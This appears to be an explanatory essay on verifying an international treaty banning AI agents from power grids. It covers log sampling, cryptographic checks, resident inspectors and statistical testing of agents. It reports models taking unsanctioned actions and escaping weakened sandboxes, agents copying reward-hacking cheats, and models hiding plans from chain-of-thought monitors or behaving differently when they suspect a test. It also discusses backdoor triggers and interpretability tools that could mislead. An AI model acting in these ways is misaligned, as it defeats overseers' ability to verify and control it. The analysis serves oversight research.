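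FlashProve remains a prototype. Its developers do not promise that their paper, the computer-checkable formal version of the protocol, and the code that actually runs all match. The workshop report had described real-time proofs for frontier models as increasingly plausible "in coming years", without giving a date. The method also covers only the model and would have to be extended to the rest of the agent. If A's officers falsely told the registered model that the substation was a replica, every proof would still be valid.

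A proof about one machine also cannot show that nothing is running on other machines, because an undeclared agent produces no proofs. If a model contacted B and claimed to be the stray, a proof could show that the message came from the same weights, but not which copy sent it.

### Sampling what the model did

Once inspectors know which model ran, they can look at its records, which should list every instruction it received and every action it took. There may be millions of records, so inspectors will probably read only some. If they read a fraction *f*, chosen at random, and *k* records show a breach, they will miss all *k* with probability (1 − *f*)^*k* and find at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

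| Records showing a breach | Chance of finding one if inspectors read 1% | Chance if they read 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 30 | 26% | 96% |
| 100 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 95% | over 99.9% |

Sampling is therefore good at detecting repeated behavior but poor at detecting a single act. If A's agents entered the grid once a month and each entry left one record that revealed it, reading 1% of the records would give B only an 11% chance of finding out within a year. If each entry left 300 such records, B would almost certainly notice the first one.

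Anthropic's search of its own test runs at first found three break-ins in about 141,000 runs. If each break-in had appeared in only one run, a random 1% sample would have had about a 3% chance of including at least one. Inspectors would have had to read about 63% of the runs to have a 95% chance.

The formula holds only if inspectors recognise every breach they read. If they miss half, reading 1% of the records gives a 78% chance of finding at least one of 300 breaches, down from 95%. A breach may also be spread across records that each look innocent. For example, the agent may find a password in one, save a file in another, and log in to a machine with an uninformative name in a third. It would therefore be better to draw whole operations at random and read each from beginning to end.

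The records also have to be complete, and A must not know in advance which ones B will choose. Every evening, A could give B a hash of that day's records. B would pick its sample weeks later, when A could no longer rewrite a record without changing the hash. A could still leave something out on the day itself. To help detect this, a device that both sides had vetted could sit on the cables leaving the cyber command and measure how much data went out, so B could check whether the records account for all of it.

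Software could avoid the sampling problem by reading every record, but the recognition problem would remain. A program that wrongly flagged one in a thousand innocent records would flag 141 out of 141,000. Someone would have to review those, any of which might contain a secret.

### Checking without reading the secrets

The treaty bans AI agents only from the power grid, so the records B wants to inspect mostly describe espionage against B that the treaty allows. An inspector from B who read them would learn which of B's ministries A had got into and how, and B could shut A out the next day. Neither country would agree to let the other inspect such records.

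The central difficulty, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford, is proving to each state that the other is following the rules while protecting both sides' most important secrets. A check that is reasonable for road traffic data may be impractical for state secrets. The group's main study, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), examines five families of possible agreements. According to its summary, detailed rules on mobile AI devices in sensitive fields, such as weapons, face "severe political challenges". State A's cyber command is not mobile, but it is about as sensitive.

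One solution, suggested by New START's covered warheads, is to let the inspector learn one number and nothing else. A could list the network addresses its agents had contacted, and B could list the addresses of its grid computers. Private set intersection, a cryptographic method, finds the addresses on both lists without revealing the rest. If the lists share no addresses, B learns only that, and A never sees B's list.

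Both sides could abuse the method. A could leave addresses off its list, or its agent could reach the substation through a hijacked computer in a third country. B could add its defence ministry's addresses to its own list to find out whether A had accessed the ministry's computers. A neutral body would have to confirm that B's list contained only grid computers, and B would have to trust that body with the list.

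Baker and colleagues warn that stronger verification could also expose sensitive information, slow innovation and concentrate power in whoever runs it. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement, because some built-in chip features could enforce rules as well as check compliance. A would want this safeguard, since B would value the ability to switch off A's chips more than the treaty.

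### Inspectors who stay

Hosts have time to prepare what visiting inspectors see. The 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range ground-launched missiles dealt with this by letting each side station up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. For 13 years, Americans at Votkinsk in Russia and Russians at Magna in Utah checked vehicles big enough to carry a banned missile.

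In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access like that of its own employees. The six METR staff have company equipment and desks and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators station in the largest banks, though its arrangement with METR is voluntary.

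METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them but can require redactions in a few categories set in advance. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Sizov, 2026) gives customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures as examples. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

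METR had already worked inside Anthropic on an earlier project with looser limits on redaction, which let Anthropic redact any non-public information. Staff equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks there from August, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could state their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

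A reader therefore knows roughly what is missing but cannot check the conclusion. The October terms should leave less out, although research methods that would help a competitor may often involve model architecture. A and B would face the same choice, because B would have to trust resident inspectors who reported only their conclusions, while A would lose its secrets if they also reported the evidence.

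Access to internal information still made a difference in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR assessed the public report after reading a private version and other internal data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Outsiders could hardly have judged that from the public version.

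Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has social ties to people at AI companies, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot withdraw. Gyges wrote this a month before the October announcement, and the ban on vetoes addresses part of the criticism. But Anthropic invited METR in and could presumably ask it to leave, whereas a treaty would give inspectors a right to be there. Baker and colleagues point out that a treaty can make refusing to cooperate a violation, so if A expelled the inspectors, B would have a case without proving that anything happened in the grid.

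A permanent inspector also becomes a security risk. METR sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, according to *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. B's inspectors would need to be at least as careful, and A would have reason to suspect that some of them worked for B's intelligence service.

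Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of verification has got ahead of the science, because AI companies rarely make safety claims that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. The promise between A and B is easier to check in this respect. An inspector with complete records could find out whether an agent sent commands to the substation, without needing a theory of what makes a model safe.

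## Verifying that a model will keep an agreement

Complete records would show B whether A's agent sent commands to the substation last year. B also wants to know whether the agent will do so next year, and inspectors have never been much help with that kind of question. American inspectors who counted warheads at Russian missile bases learned how many there were, but very little about when Moscow would use them. Governments infer each other's intentions from speeches, spying and past conduct because they can't repeatedly test how a cabinet would respond to the same crisis.

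If A's promise depends on its AI agents refusing to enter the grid, B is relying on the model's disposition, meaning how it tends to behave across situations, including untested ones. Inspectors can study this disposition by offering a copy of the model the substation's password as many times as they like, reading what it writes before it acts, and examining the numbers inside it.

Verifiers would have to test the agent as its operator runs it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents two products built on the same underlying model, one with much stricter safeguards than the other. If one product passed a test, that would not show that the other would pass, even though their weights are identical.

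### How many clean tests are enough

If an agent breaches the treaty in a fraction *p* of its actions, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests without a breach is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Inspectors who want 95% confidence need this chance to be no more than 5%, which gives *n* ≈ 3/*p*. To show that a breach happens less than once in 10,000 actions, they need about 30,000 clean tests. If one test shows a breach, they need about 47,000 tests in total to support the same claim.

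Thirty thousand tests are easy to run, but passing them all would not rule out a breach rate of one in 10,000. At that rate, an agent that takes a million actions a day would breach the treaty about 100 times a day.

| Breach rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Breaches at that rate, with a million actions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 a day |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 100 a day |
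| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 1 a day |
| 1 in 365 million | 1.1 billion | 1 a year |

Inspectors need about three years' worth of tests without a violation to vouch for one year of an agent's work. They could run many copies of the agent at once, but they would also have to invent a billion situations that differ enough from one another to be worth testing.

Inspectors can learn more by testing an agent when it has a chance to break the treaty than by sampling its actions at random. Most of a mapping agent's actions give it no chance to enter a power grid. If one in a thousand does, 30,000 randomly chosen actions include only about 30 such chances, and even if the agent refused them all, its breach rate could still be nearly 10% per chance. If inspectors instead gave the agent 30,000 chances and it refused them all, they could conclude that the rate was below one in 10,000 per chance. An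 agent that met a thousand chances a day would then breach the treaty at most about once in ten days.

A breach rate can depend heavily on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four incidents in a search for break-ins by its own models, or about one in 120 million across roughly 481 million transcripts. Counting only the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan flagged for signs of internet access makes the rate one in 2.3 million. The original search, which covered only hacking tests that might have had internet access, found three incidents, a rate of one in 47,000. This last figure is the most useful to the other party to an agreement, since a model with no way out of its test environment could not have broken into anything.

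Bad dispositions are much easier to detect than good ones. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately left internet access on in its cybersecurity exercise, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about a tenth to a third, but B would not need a more precise figure to reject the model. Even 43 runs without an unsanctioned action would only have ruled out rates above about 7%.

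### Models that suspect a test

B can apply this arithmetic to real use only if the tests resemble real use. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute found in December 2026 that in 96% of cases a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

If A's model had the same habit and kept the treaty only when it suspected a test, only 1,200 of 30,000 clean tests would give B any evidence about real use, and they would rule out only breach rates above one in 400. This is the worst case, because a model that considers whether it is being tested may dismiss the idea or behave the same either way.

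Anthropic has looked for signs that a model's suspicion of being tested affects its choices. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge then scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of a test had shaped an actual choice. Mythos 5.2 scored that high in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But as cheema points out in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the company gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

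A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in replications of the UK exercise, Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated. An agent that thinks a substation is fake has less reason to leave it alone. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is good advice for inspectors too, since A could otherwise excuse every failed test by saying that its agent knew nothing was at stake.

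One such measure comes from tests in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running software. Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox and counted how often each model used credentials or files from outside it. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

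The drop from 39% to about 3% is far too large to be due to chance. The gap between 3.3% and 3.1% is almost meaningless, because inspectors would need more than 100,000 scenarios per model to tell those rates apart reliably. The 3.1% rate doesn't describe ordinary work, because Anthropic built the scenarios around a weakness. But it would worry B, whose grid also has weaknesses, because an agent with that rate that came across ten of them would have a 27% chance of exploiting at least one.

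It is also unclear what caused the improvement. Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic accepts that this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the UK institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of training or because they realised they were being evaluated.

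B could run one kind of test without a convincing laboratory by placing decoy substations on its own networks, where A's agents would find them while doing real work. If an agent entered a decoy, B would have evidence about the agent A had actually deployed, without needing A's cooperation. The treaty would need to define entering a decoy as a breach, because otherwise A could reply that no power grid was involved.

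### Agents that copy each other

Testing one agent at a time can also miss how it behaves around other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examined a simple form of cheating in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems, but one of the tests of their code was faulty and rejected correct code. An honest agent could submit the correct code anyway or report the faulty test. A cheating agent wrote code specifically to pass the faulty test, which its instructions forbade.

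When agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then kept the model and the rule the same but let agents see a shared record of their teammates' work. Of those that saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop other agents from copying them. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record copied it. Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents with unlabelled submissions, where 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

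Some of these results are reassuring. In the networks, none of the agents cheated on a second problem. Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came before the system had accepted a cheat. In one experiment a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did after one warning and 2 after two. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But the same model used outside credentials or files in 3.3% of Anthropic's sandbox scenarios, so it did not always follow other rules as reliably. And 84 clean results rule out only failure rates above about 3.5%.

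Vaid studied only programming problems with a faulty test and planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the figures may not carry over to power grids. But if each agent in a team of sixteen had a 7% chance of breaking a rule, there would be a 69% chance that at least one of them did, and the others might then follow. The formula for clean tests assumes that breaches are independent, but these would come in clusters, so B might see no breaches for eleven months and then find sixteen agents in its grid on the same night.

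Inspectors should therefore test whole teams, and give some of them a record in which an earlier agent entered the grid and nobody objected. If A's cyber command leaves an unpunished intrusion in its agents' shared notes, the agents may treat it as permission.

### Written reasoning and internal activity

A model's working notes could show B why the model refused. An agent that stays out of the substation because the treaty forbids entry is more reliable than one that stays out because it thinks the password is out of date, although both pass the test. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from AI companies, government and research groups, calls such notes a unique opportunity to catch an intention to misbehave. It also warns that monitoring them misses some misbehaviour and that the opportunity may not last.

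The notes may leave out the real reason or give a bad one. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 gave invalid justifications for believing its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. An inspector who only interviewed the model about the rules would have been misled.

A could unintentionally make the notes less reliable. Vaid describes earlier research in which developers penalised a model whenever a monitor caught it planning to cheat. Under heavy training, the model kept cheating and wrote reasoning that hid its intention. If B's inspectors reported every suspicious passage and A trained its agents until the reports stopped, the agents might learn to hide their plans better. A sensible treaty would forbid training on the inspectors' findings, although B would struggle to check compliance.

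Models also need written reasoning less than they used to. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) predicted that oversight would become harder. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that states could agree to limit reasoning and communication that nobody can interpret. Such limits would preserve a way to check every other promise about AI agents, so A and B would do well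 to agree on them early.

The alternative is to examine what happens inside the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses two copies of a model to translate its activations into text. One copy describes a set of activations, and the other tries to rebuild them from the description alone. Training rewards a close match, so a description that leaves out too much scores poorly.

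The method found cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but did not say so. Researchers also deliberately misaligned a model and had AI agents try to find out what was wrong with it. Agents that had the method did better than those without it, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data. B is unlikely to see A's training data either, because A probably won't hand it over.

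But the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, so a description could in principle work as a private code between the two copies and still mislead a human reader. Anthropic runs monitors based on such tools, but its interpretability team said in December 2026 that they were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

A treaty would need a still higher standard. Anthropic uses these tools on its own models, which nobody has trained to fool them, whereas A might train its model to fool the tool B planned to use. For now, an alarming reading is a good reason for B to investigate, but B should give little weight to a reassuring one.

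### Who does the testing

B would trust its own tests most. It could keep them secret until it ran them, so that A could not train its agent to pass them. But B would then learn how A's agent thinks and where it fails, and could use that knowledge to trick or disable it. If B received the agent's weights, it could also copy them.

A could limit the damage by keeping the weights and letting B send in questions. B would then need the identity checks that show which model is answering, and could not look inside the model. Testing would also give A detailed records of B's control systems, because a realistic test of whether an agent will enter B's grid needs a realistic copy of that grid.

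A neutral body could hold both sides' models and tests without showing either side's to the other. The difficulty is giving it enough access and independence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) explains that METR, which later received employee-like access at Anthropic, relied solely on the internal version of the company's August risk report when reviewing part of it. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication, though it did neither. A body that checked A's agents on those terms would mostly be checking what A had written about them.

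Such a body would also need a supply of new tests and probably AI systems to help write and grade them. Developers already use the models under test for some of this work. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* notes that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex both helped debug the infrastructure used to evaluate them, so a misaligned model could have sabotaged its own evaluation. A neutral body should not use A's model to test A's agent, and ideally would not use B's model either.

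It would also have to decide beforehand what counts as passing. Anthropic and the UK institute could not agree on why newer models behaved better, and a government looking for a reason to leave a treaty would have more motive to dispute the results. A and B could avoid some of these disputes by agreeing on the number of tests, the kinds of situation and the highest acceptable breach rate before anyone sees a result.

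The third option is for A and B to build one model together. Each would see the training data and keep a copy of the finished weights, so each could run as many secret tests as it liked. Neither would have to wonder what the other had done during a private training run.

This would not remove every suspicion. One side could slip in training examples that teach the model to behave differently when its input contains a particular phrase, and 30,000 ordinary tests would not include that phrase. Tools for reading the model's internal activity might find such a trigger, but A and B could not count on it. They could reduce the risk by letting each side reject any data it did not understand, though this would slow the project and probably weaken the model. Both sides would also have to agree to each later update.

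A jointly built model would also be nearly useless for spying, because A's cyber command would not map B's networks with an agent that B had tested ten thousand times and knew how to deceive. A joint model suits work that both states want done impartially, such as staffing a joint inspectorate, comparing the two lists of network addresses or giving a first opinion on whether an action breaches the treaty. A neutral body would still have to examine each side's national agents, perhaps using the joint model to do so.

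### How an AI party could check the humans

If an AI system were itself a party, it would also need some assurance that the humans would keep the agreement. B could run a copy of the stray agent's model through 30,000 negotiations to see how it behaves. The agent could not test B's government this way and, like any state, would have to judge B by its conduct.

The model would also have to establish what B had done. Anthropic's models mistook real systems for part of a simulation, and a model could as easily mistake a simulation for reality. A tester could have written the signed agreement, the news reports about it and the friendly message from B's foreign minister that the model reads.

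An agent on A's own servers has no good way to verify a promise from B, because A controls everything the agent sees and can change its weights. The stray can do somewhat better by comparing sources in several countries and checking a digital signature against a key that B's government published years earlier. This would show that the promise came from B, though not that B will keep it. For that, the stray would have to rely on a record of earlier exchanges or on a third state that held something of value until B did what it promised.

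Memory is another weakness. If B gained control of a copy, it could make an offer, study the reply, erase the copy's memory and try again with different wording until it found the least the copy would accept. The stray could deposit a hash of its notes with a third party each day. A copy could then check its notes against the hash to see whether somebody had altered them, but only if it could reach the third party.

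B needs convincing fake offers to learn what the stray will do, but each one gives the stray another reason to doubt the next real offer. Under Anthropic's written principles, Claude should behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. B could learn far more from testing an AI party that behaved this way, but that party would also reveal its real bargaining position in every test.

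B could go on faking substations in its tests but promise never to fake an offer, much as some writers propose that AI companies never lie to their models about deals. A neutral tester could log every test, so that someone other than B would know if B broke that promise.
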